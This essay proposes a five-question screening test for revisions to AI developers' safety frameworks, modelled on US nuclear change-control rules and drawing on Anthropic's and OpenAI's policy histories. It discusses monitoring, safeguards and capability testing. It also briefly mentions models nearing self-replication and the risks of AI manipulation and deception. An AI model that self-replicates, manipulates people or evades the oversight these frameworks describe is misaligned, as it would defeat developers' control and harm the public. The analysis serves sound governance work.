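# A screening test for revisions to frontier AI safety frameworks

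## Safety frameworks and how they are revised today

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. These capabilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by letting a model attack computer systems unaided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published their own.

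Developers adopted these policies voluntarily and amend them on their own authority. The amendments now matter to more people because legislators have borrowed from the policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### From threshold to test to safeguard

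Safety frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, security controls, or monitoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model reaches High when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical when it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

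OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical cybersecurity capability as a model's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI first judged that Astra might be that capable. After more evaluations, it announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, which add overhead. Two weeks before the announcement, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

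Developers test at intervals, and a model can cross a capability threshold between two tests. A framework may therefore include a safety buffer, which is the distance between the warning level at which a developer acts and the threshold. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) adjusted for better algorithms, and developers use it to measure how far a model is from the last one they tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple, so effective compute increases ninefold. A developer that made this increase without testing along the way would overrun a sixfold buffer. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised new tests whenever effective compute had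 more than doubled, which would mean three rounds of tests over a ninefold increase.

Even a test run on time can miss a capability if the testers don't put enough effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. In 2023 OpenAI undertook to test versions of its models that it had trained further for the misuse in question, without safeguards, to approximate the worst case it knew of. Practice can fall short of such commitments. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a self-review from October 2024, in which the company admits that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, where testers run a model many times and keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, where they have it write out its reasoning first. Anthropic judged the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities to be low.

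### The versions so far

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stop at September 2025.

| Developer | Framework | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023); second version (15 April 2025); rewrite under way in August 2026 |
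| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; February 2025; September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft, February 2025; full version, August 2025 |

Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework appeared within four and a half months in 2026. The revisions vary greatly in size. Version 2.2 amended a footnote, and version 3.0, nine months later, was a comprehensive rewrite.

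Developers also change their commitments without issuing a new version of their framework. Anthropic keeps its goals for future safety work in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it removed one goal on 19 October 2026 after completing it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The same post recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use) and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use or from internal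 use to the public. Tracking only numbered versions would miss these changes, so a screening test has to treat any change to a framework's commitments as a revision, including changes to footnotes, definitions and documents it relies on.

### Who decides on a revision

Under Anthropic's published procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees Anthropic alongside the board. Anthropic then publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the changes in a changelog. The procedure is the same whether a change corrects a footnote or rewrites the policy, and whether it tightens or loosens a rule.

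No outsider has to approve a revision beforehand. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The check doesn't cover substance, and it compares Anthropic's conduct only with its own policy, so a company that loosened a rule and then followed the looser rule would pass.

### The argument over free revision

Developers defend their freedom to revise by pointing to how little they knew when they wrote the early drafts. OpenAI called its framework a living document in 2023 and again in 2025, and Anthropic uses the phrase too. The defense has merit, since OpenAI described its own 2023 thresholds as speculative. By 2025 it could improve models through advances in reasoning, sometimes without a major new training run, so a testing schedule based only on training compute would have missed some gains. Anthropic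 reported in its 2024 self-review that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed around the sixfold buffer, and that it had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence. If a company could not amend such a rule, it would have to break it or claim more precision than it had.

In 2026 Anthropic added the argument that the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations on its own. It also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

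Many revisions make a framework stricter. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. If every revision had to wait for an external panel, these changes would have been delayed too, and developers would have had a reason to put less in writing.

Critics answer that a developer isn't bound by a commitment it can revise at will. Developers write rules in advance so that the rules will hold when they become inconvenient, and by then the developer has an expensive model, waiting customers and close rivals. The critics' best evidence comes from Anthropic's own texts. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Nine months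 later, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the split between company plans and industry recommendations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays the charge by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including delaying a model and supporting California's SB 53. Those decisions are decent evidence of how the present management behaves, but much weaker evidence of what the written policy would oblige a later management to do.

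Revisable commitments still have some value, though. Anthropic says its policy forced through work that would otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities, and a company that retreats in public damages its reputation. Anthropic also makes its retreats fairly easy to find. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out under five headings what had changed in the policy since the previous report. But the damage to a company's reputation depends on outsiders noticing a change and understanding what it does. They noticed version 3.0, whereas a reworded definition or a longer testing interval is far easier to miss.

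The testing interval also shows why good faith is not enough to establish that a revision is sound. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late because the team was improving its elicitation, and Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. The reason was sensible, since better elicitation makes a test more likely to detect a capability. But a longer interval also gives a model three more months to gain capabilities that nobody has tested for, and it saves the developer time and staff. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefits justified the added risk, but only Anthropic, which stood to gain from the change, had to decide.

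UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report of November 2026, reports that Anthropic is considering a further update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that relies on Gizmodo, adds that in a stock-market filing of 10 November the company treated its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research as already reached. If this second-hand report is right, Anthropic's next revision may concern a threshold it has already reached, and the company listed its shares that same month.

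The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. A post by thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic writes in its policy that third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry recommendations. Few critics would want a company to keep a test it knows is bad. The two camps still disagree about which revisions a developer should be able to make alone.

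Two existing clauses offer a partial answer. Anthropic has committed to try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to meet them. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it has confirmed that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, and determined that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Both developers accept that loosening a commitment needs a better reason than tightening one, but each still judges its own reasons.

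### Five screening questions

Licensed industries have had to sort changes in this way for decades. The test below is modelled mainly on Section 50.59, the US nuclear rule that determines which changes to a plant need the regulator's approval first. The test is a candidate design assembled from such rules, not an established practice among AI developers. Whether rules made for reactors suit AI companies is an open question.

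Whoever applies the test compares the proposed revision with the baseline, meaning the version in force when the developer proposes the change, and answers five questions:

1. Detection question: Does the revision cause more than a minimal increase in the chance that a dangerous capability goes undetected?
2. Buffer question: Does the revision cause more than a minimal reduction in a safety buffer?
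3. Safeguard question: Does the revision reduce any required safeguard in strength, scope or certainty?
4. Authority question: Does the revision move a safety decision to a person or body less independent of commercial management?
5. Exit question: Does the revision add a condition under which a commitment lapses, or make compliance harder for outsiders to check?

Each question can be answered "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and "cannot tell" counts as yes. Without that rule, a developer could clear a revision by not investigating its effects. If all five answers are no, the developer may adopt the revision on its own, but it must record its reasons and publish a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. If any answer is yes, the decision goes at least to the board, and for some answers it must go outside the company before the revision can take effect.

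## How nuclear change control decides which changes need approval

A nuclear plant in the United States runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but its operator regularly changes valves, pump seals, written procedures and other parts of the plant and its operation. The NRC needs to review some of these changes so that the plant doesn't gradually become different from the one it licensed, but reviewing all of them would fill its engineers' time with minor changes. Since 1962, Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations has let operators make changes without prior approval unless a change meets one of a list of criteria.

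The rule depends on the final safety analysis report that an operator submits when applying for a licence. The report describes the plant, the limits it must stay within and the analyses of how it would respond to accidents. The operator has to keep the report up to date and judges each proposed change against it.

### From a proposed change to a licence amendment

Under the current text of *Changes, tests, and experiments* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an operator first checks whether the rule applies. It does not apply where another regulation has more specific criteria, as with emergency plans and quality assurance. It also does not cover changes to the technical specifications, the part of the licence that contains the limits of most immediate importance to public safety, which always need a licence amendment.

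In the screening step that follows, a modification, addition or removal counts as a change only if it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced the present wording, gives the example of the bearings in a pump. The safety report may never mention the bearings, but it describes what the pump must do, so an operator who changes the bearings has to ask whether the pump will still do it. Under the same notice, taking a component out of service for maintenance needs no evaluation, but leaving it out for a long time has the same effect as removing it.

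If the change passes through the screen, the operator evaluates it against eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment before going ahead if the change would:

1. make an accident that the safety report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
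4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

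A change that meets any one of the criteria needs NRC approval. If a change meets none, the operator writes down why, keeps the record and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Under the AI test's internal route, a mistake becomes visible sooner because the developer publishes its redline when it adopts the revision.

In a nuclear plant, "screening" is the early step that discards changes too trivial to evaluate. The five screening questions for safety frameworks instead serve the same purpose as the eight criteria. The AI test has no separate early step, so a corrected typo goes through the same five questions as a new threshold, although answering them for a typo should take only a minute.

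Meeting a criterion also doesn't mean that a change is unsafe. Until 1999 the regulation called such a change an "unreviewed safety question", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped the phrase because people confused the need for approval with a finding about safety. A yes to one of the five questions should likewise mean only that someone other than the people proposing the revision ought to look at it. Good revisions can get a yes, and Anthropic's longer testing interval might well have been one of them.

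### Why "may be increased" became "more than a minimal increase"

Under the old test, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or if a "margin of safety" was reduced. Read strictly, the first condition required approval for any increase, however small, and the word "may" extended it to increases that were only possible.

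Operators and inspectors disagreed for years over how strictly to read the regulation. A 1989 industry guide read it more loosely, and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to endorse the guide because parts of it were inconsistent with the regulation. When the staff published their own reading in 1997, many commenters strongly opposed it. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), which proposed rewriting the regulation, describes how too strict a reading diverts engineers to inconsequential changes, while too loose a reading lets safety margins erode without review, particularly when several changes add up.

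The Commission set the threshold at "more than a minimal increase" and argued that minimal increases could not have altered its original decision to license a plant. The plants had slack because the Commission had sorted accidents into only a few broad classes of frequency when it licensed them, and had set radiation limits conservatively. Designers had also assumed worst-case values for things like temperature, flow and instrument error.

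Industry wanted the change. Utilities sent 35 of the 60 sets of comments, and individuals sent only six. Forty commenters endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. But the Commission turned down several industry requests, including one to let calculated doses rise to the legal limit without review.

Whether an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is "minimal" is a matter of judgement, and an increase counts only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. Under the Commission's formula for consequences, an operator may raise the calculated dose by up to a tenth of the gap between that dose and the legal limit, provided the new dose also stays within any lower guideline that NRC reviewers use for that accident.

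Suppose a plant calculates that a fuel-handling accident would give a person at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose), against a limit of 300 and a guideline of 75. The operator may add up to a tenth of the 250 rem between the calculated dose and the limit, which is 25 rem, so a change that brings the dose to 70 passes. At another plant, the calculated dose is 25 rem and a change would raise it to 65. That increase of 40 rem exceeds the plant's allowance of 27.5, so the operator must apply for an amendment, even though the resulting dose would be lower than the first plant's. The allowance shrinks as the calculated dose approaches the limit. Control-room staff may receive no more than 5 rem in an accident, so a plant with a calculated control-room dose of 4 rem can add only 0.1.

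An AI developer can't copy this formula without a number for the risk and a number for the limit. The Commission's reason for tolerating small increases doesn't carry over easily either. It knew that the plants had spare safety margin, whereas Anthropic conceded in 2024 that it had no technique for confidently predicting a safety buffer. The tolerance in the AI test has to rest on the Commission's other, practical argument that flagging every tiny change makes the important ones easy to miss.

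The 1999 rewrite also changed how the rule treats uncertainty. The Commission replaced "may be created" with "would create", so operators no longer had to prove that a change had not created a new kind of accident. It also accepted industry guidance that an operator need not count an increase if the uncertainties are too large to conclude that the probability has really changed. The AI test instead counts "cannot tell" as yes, which is close to how the pre-1999 rule treated unknown effects, but it tolerates small effects as the post-1999 rule does.

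That choice is defensible because a plant's operator starts from a detailed analysis of the plant that the regulator has already reviewed, so failing to find a trend is some evidence that none exists. A developer may fail to find one because it never ran a comparison. However, the test could bring back the burden the NRC was trying to remove. A sensible reading of the test would let a developer answer no if it has compared the old and new procedures and found no discernible difference, and keep "cannot tell" for developers with no comparison to show.

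### What replaced the margin of safety

The third part of the old test caused the most trouble because the regulation never defined "margin of safety". Plants have margins at many levels, in worst-case assumptions, spare pumps, conservative computer models and the limits themselves. The Commission concluded that some of these margins matter far more than others and that it would be hard to specify which.

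The Commission considered controlling every input to the safety analyses, but rejected that because each assumed flow rate would then have been as binding as a technical specification. Many commenters wanted it to delete the margin test and rely on the other criteria. The Commission refused to rely on those criteria alone, partly because it was uncertain how operators would apply them to particular changes. Instead, it replaced the margin test with the last two criteria on the present list. One protects the limits that a plant must meet, and the other protects the methods an operator uses to show that the plant meets them.

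The barrier criterion covers the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system and the containment structure. An operator needs approval to exceed the limits on these barriers by even a minimal amount. It also needs approval to make a limit stricter, because the Commission considers altering any limit to be a fundamental change to the design. As long as every barrier stays within its limits, though, the operator has a lot of freedom. In one of the Commission's examples, a safety report states that emergency pumps deliver 700 gallons of water a minute, but tests show that they now deliver only 500. If the operator's analysis, using the same method as before, shows that 500 gallons a minute keeps every barrier within its limits, the operator may keep the pumps and correct the report without approval.

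The buffer question is more like the discarded margin test than the barrier criterion, because the buffer is itself a margin and the question protects it directly, not only the threshold behind it. This works where a framework states the buffer as a figure, such as a sixfold increase in effective compute. Where a framework mentions a buffer without defining it, reviewers will run into the same disputes as the NRC's inspectors.

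The methods criterion is meant to prevent an operator from revising an analysis, updating the safety report, and then changing the plant without approval because the new analysis makes the change look acceptable. The NRC therefore treats a new method as a change in its own right. Without seeking approval for the change, an operator may alter part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and it may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use. Results are conservative if they come out closer to the limit, which makes the plant look worse. They are essentially the same if they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis, which the operator can show by running both methods on identical plant conditions.

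AI developers could apply this criterion almost as written. A developer that wants to replace a set of biology evaluations would run the old set and the new one on the same model, with the same elicitation. If the new set shows equal or greater capability, the developer may switch. If it shows less, the old set may have exaggerated the model's capability, but the developer shouldn't be the only judge of that.

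The NRC is proposing to relax this part of the rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators with an acceptable programme for validating their models could change methods that previously needed NRC review. They could also use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, supports the plan and describes it as a shift from approving each model to approving operators' process for validating them. But the committee found little guidance on how operators should decide whether safety margins remain adequate, and recommended that staff concentrate on those judgements in early audits of changes that operators approve themselves.

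The proposed relaxation was not yet in force when the NRC finalized a separate rule on reusing government test data. The NRC called that rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the same executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The proposal would give AI developers limited support if they cited it as a reason to trust their own method changes, because the NRC would still approve the validation programme beforehand and could audit the results. No AI developer answers to a body that does either for its evaluation methods.

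### Two related nuclear tests

When an operator applies for an amendment, the NRC uses a coarser test to decide how to handle the application. Under 10 CFR 50.92 (eCFR, *Issuance of amendment*), it asks whether the amendment would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an analysed accident, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. If so, the NRC must give notice before it acts and complete any hearing before it issues the amendment. This test still uses the undefined term "margin of safety", but that causes less trouble because the NRC itself applies the test.

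Together, the two regulations create three levels of scrutiny. The operator handles minimal changes, the NRC reviews larger ones, and the public can demand a hearing before the NRC approves significant ones. The AI test also has three routes, but its middle route ends with the company's own board, while the middle level of nuclear review goes to the regulator.

The second related rule is 10 CFR 53.1550, which covers change control under Part 53, a licensing framework that reactor developers can choose instead of the older rules. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026). CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* reprints the text of the rule, which requires an operator to get an amendment if a change causes "more than a minimal decrease in defense in depth". Defence in depth means relying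 on several independent protections, so that no single failure releases radioactive material.

This criterion suits safety frameworks better than most of Section 50.59 does, because it covers the arrangement of protections as a whole and needs no accident frequencies. A developer that requires both a classifier and human monitoring has defence in depth, and loses some of it by making either optional. Part 53 also requires an amendment whenever an operator moves equipment out of the "safety-related" class, however small the effect. This rule is a useful precedent for the safeguard question.

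### Matching the criteria to the five questions

Of the nuclear criteria, the one on methods has the closest counterpart in AI safety frameworks, and the one on accident frequency has none. Nuclear operators have analysed a fixed set of accidents and assigned each to a rough frequency class, from events they expect about once a year to those they never expect in the life of a plant but must still design for, so the NRC can ask whether an accident has become more frequent. Safety frameworks describe capabilities and what people might do with them, so a developer could only guess how much more often a catastrophe would occur under a revised framework.

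| Section 50.59 criterion | Nearest question | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent accidents | None | Frameworks contain no set of analysed accidents with expected frequencies |
| Likelier equipment malfunction | Safeguard question | The criterion concerns how equipment performs; the question concerns what a framework requires |
| Worse consequences of an accident or a malfunction (two criteria) | None | Operators calculate radiation doses; AI developers have no common unit of harm |
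| New type of accident | Detection question | A revision doesn't create a capability, but dropping one from the test list can hide it |
| Malfunction with a new result | Safeguard question | Relevant only when a developer swaps one kind of safeguard for another that fails differently |
| Barrier limit exceeded or altered | Buffer and safeguard questions | The limit resembles a capability threshold, and the buffer lies in front of it; the criterion also catches stricter limits |
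| Departure from a method of evaluation | Detection question | Close match, but no regulator approves methods for testing AI models |
| None | Authority question | The NRC leaves reporting lines and job titles out of Section 50.59 |
| None | Exit question | Section 50.59 presupposes a licence and inspectors, so a plant's obligations don't depend on the operator's own wording |

The two questions without a nuclear counterpart concern matters that other parts of the nuclear system cover. A plant's quality assurance plan covers much of its organisation, and a separate regulation controls changes to that plan. AI developers use a single document to write the commitment, name the person who judges compliance and decide how much outsiders may see, so a test for revisions has to cover all three. The nuclear precedent does not directly support these two questions, so they need their own arguments.

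### Why two questions allow small changes and three do not

The detection and buffer questions cover only effects that are more than minimal, while the safeguard, authority and exit questions cover any reduction. The chance of missing a capability varies continuously, and almost any edit to a test suite raises or lowers it slightly. Estimates of a buffer in effective compute also shift whenever a developer improves its measurements. If every slight change counted on these two questions, nearly all revisions would fail, and developers would learn to treat a yes as a formality.

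The other three questions can mostly be answered from the text, by checking whether the framework still requires a safeguard in the same terms and whether the same body still decides. Even a small edit can matter a great deal here. A one-line clause allowing a developer to suspend its commitments if a rival moves ahead can release it from everything else in the document. The NRC drew a similar distinction in 1999, when it allowed minimal increases in likelihood but treated any change that invalidates a specific commitment to redundancy, diversity or separation of equipment as automatically more than minimal.

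Safeguards vary continuously too, but the question concerns required safeguards, so a slight drop in performance that still meets the requirement need not go to the board. If a framework requires a classifier to block at least 95% of dangerous requests, a developer can replace one that blocks 99% with one that blocks 98.9% without revising the framework, just as the operator with the weaker pumps could keep them while the barriers stayed within their limits. Lowering the requirement to 94% would be a revision, and would count. An awkward side effect is that the vaguer the requirement, the more a developer can weaken its safeguards without changing the framework's text.

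### The baseline and the anchor baseline

Each of the five questions is a comparison, so the answers depend on which document the reviewer compares the revision with. Section 50.59 uses the safety report "as updated", including changes the operator has made since it last sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a new edition. The NRC wanted operators to judge each change against complete and accurate information about the current plant, not the plant as it was when licensed. The AI test likewise compares each revision with the version in force.

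If inspectors find that a plant differs from its safety report and the operator would rather correct the report than the plant, the NRC's rule of thumb is to treat the correction as a proposed change that needs evaluation. AI developers are likely to face the same temptation to change the document instead. If a company skips a required test and then deletes the requirement, it has revised its framework, and the revision should be compared with the text that included the requirement.

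The NRC keeps the scope of the baseline fairly narrow. Some commenters asked it to include staff safety evaluations, selected commitments by the operator and other licensing documents, and it declined. It can afford to, because other regulations control many documents outside the report. No such regulations stand behind a developer's blog posts and test protocols, so the baseline for a safety framework has to include:

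- the framework itself, with its footnotes, definitions and appendices;
- separate documents that set goals or duties under it, such as Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap;
- the evaluation and elicitation protocols that determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold;
- the security or other standards that the framework cites, in the edition in force at the time;
- public promises by the company that add to the framework, such as Amodei's 14-day wait.

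Developers have good reasons to keep some protocols private, since a published biology test can leak into training data or help someone who wants to cause harm. They can still give a dated copy to an outside party so that a later reviewer can see what changed.

If the baseline moves with each revision, a series of small changes can use up much of the margin. Under the dose formula, the operator of the plant with a calculated dose of 25 rem and a limit of 300 may raise the dose to 52.5 rem in one change, assuming no lower guideline applies. If the operator measures each new allowance from the latest dose, seven such changes bring the dose to about 168 rem and use up more than half of the original margin, though none is large enough to need approval. In practice, NRC staff would see the summaries and could step in. The NRC's 2026 proposal would also cap a plant's cumulative risk for changes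 that operators justify with numerical risk results.

Safety frameworks have neither protection, so the AI test adds an anchor baseline, which has no equivalent in Section 50.59. The developer answers the five questions twice, comparing the revision first with the version in force and then with the anchor, an older version that stays frozen. A yes in either comparison counts. Suppose a developer repeatedly extends a three-month testing interval by two weeks until it reaches five months. Each extension might pass as minimal when compared with the version in force, but the later ones would not when compared with the anchor.

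The anchor should be the last version that independent reviewers examined as a whole or, if there is none, the first version that the developer put into force. First versions contain mistakes, so comparing revisions with an old anchor will flag some that only correct early errors. A developer can avoid this by submitting its current framework to a full independent review, which makes the reviewed version the new anchor.

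The moving baseline can also penalize caution. Commenters on the 1999 rule pointed out that if an operator made a plant safer and later reversed part of the improvement, the second change might need approval that would have been unnecessary without the first. The Commission kept the current value as the reference anyway. In the AI test, a developer that volunteers a stricter rule and later withdraws it will likewise get a yes against the baseline, even if the framework ends up exactly where the anchor was. To avoid this, a developer could introduce the stricter rule as a trial with a published end date. Ending the trial on schedule would then follow the existing text and require no revision.

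## Does the revision make a dangerous capability likelier to go undetected?

A developer detects a dangerous capability only if five things go right. Its framework has to track that kind of capability and define the threshold so that a model with the capability meets it. A test has to run before the capability can do harm. The testers have to bring out the capability, and the people who read the results have to recognise what they show. A revision can weaken any of these steps, sometimes in ways that are hard to see in a redline.

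### The chance of detection as a product

The chance of detection is the product of five probabilities, one for each link:

P(detection) = tracking × wording × timing × elicitation × judgement

Each factor is the probability that its link holds given that all the earlier links hold, so the formula doesn't assume the links are independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that elicitation works 80% of the time, timing 90%, and tracking, wording and judgement 95% each. The product is about 62%, so the developer misses nearly four dangerous capabilities in ten, although no single link looks bad. If a revision lets testers put in less effort and elicitation falls to 70%, detection drops to 54%. If a revision instead takes two points off every link, detection drops to 55%. A screener might judge each of those five small edits minimal on its own, so the screener has to consider their combined effect.

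Any figures for these probabilities would be little better than guesses, so a screener can't calculate an answer from them. The formula is more useful for finding which factors a revision changes and how much another would have to improve to compensate. It also shows that if one factor is zero, improving the others can't help. For example, when a developer stops tracking a capability, it also stops testing for it, however good the tests were.

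### Dropping a category: persuasion

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model reached Medium if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper op-ed, High if it was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

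OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category. The company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, but didn't specify which ones they fail. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on investigating misuse and on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

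In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi could find only one criterion of the five that would exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He objected that people might never remedy such harm because the model would have persuaded them not to. He also doubted that society could respond adequately to a model at the old Critical level.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems approached them. But a safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told the reporters that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and harder to define than help with weapons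 or cyberattacks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic who regards OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety also thought the removal seemed right, though they were still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. Investigations of misuse find a capability only once people are using it, so the revision makes a dangerous capability more likely to go undetected.

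The best defence of the removal is that persuasion is hard to measure. If OpenAI's old persuasion tests revealed almost nothing, dropping them made almost no difference to detection, and a developer that could prove this from its records could fairly answer no to this question. But researchers can measure some forms of persuasion. Goldman and Kahn mention work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI also relied on its criteria in general and published no evidence that the old tests had failed.

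OpenAI kept autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, and nuclear and radiological weapons in its framework but demoted them to "Research Categories", which it studies but does not promise to measure for each major deployment. thezvi accepted the nuclear change because he considers biological weapons by far the larger threat, but he objected to demoting autonomy because he thought models were already close to being able to replicate themselves. A screener should treat a demotion like a removal unless the developer keeps testing the capability on a schedule.

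OpenAI also dropped its commitment to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet named. thezvi thought this defeated the purpose of the category, because OpenAI would now revise its framework only after a danger became known. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the deletion, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. If OpenAI did ignore it, the deletion changed little in practice, but the screener still has to count it because the baseline is the framework's text.

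### Rewording a threshold: AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described that speed-up as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explains in its update log that readers could have taken this to mean a doubling in either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, specifies the first meaning.

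In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean growth of about 81-fold, or two years' growth in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since progress also depends on things like the supply of compute. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive could therefore have crossed the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 and still be well short of it under version 3.1.

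The point of comparison changed too. Version 3.0 referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, while version 3.1 refers to the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If researchers working without AI would now progress faster than they did in 2018–2024, because they have more computers and colleagues, the new wording sets a higher threshold. Nobody can directly observe the rate of progress without AI, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

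Anthropic presented the change as a clarification. In its log, it described version 3.1 as two minor updates, neither of which significantly changes the substance of the policy. It was a little more forthcoming in the changelog inside the policy, where it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that bring the threshold closer to what it had intended.

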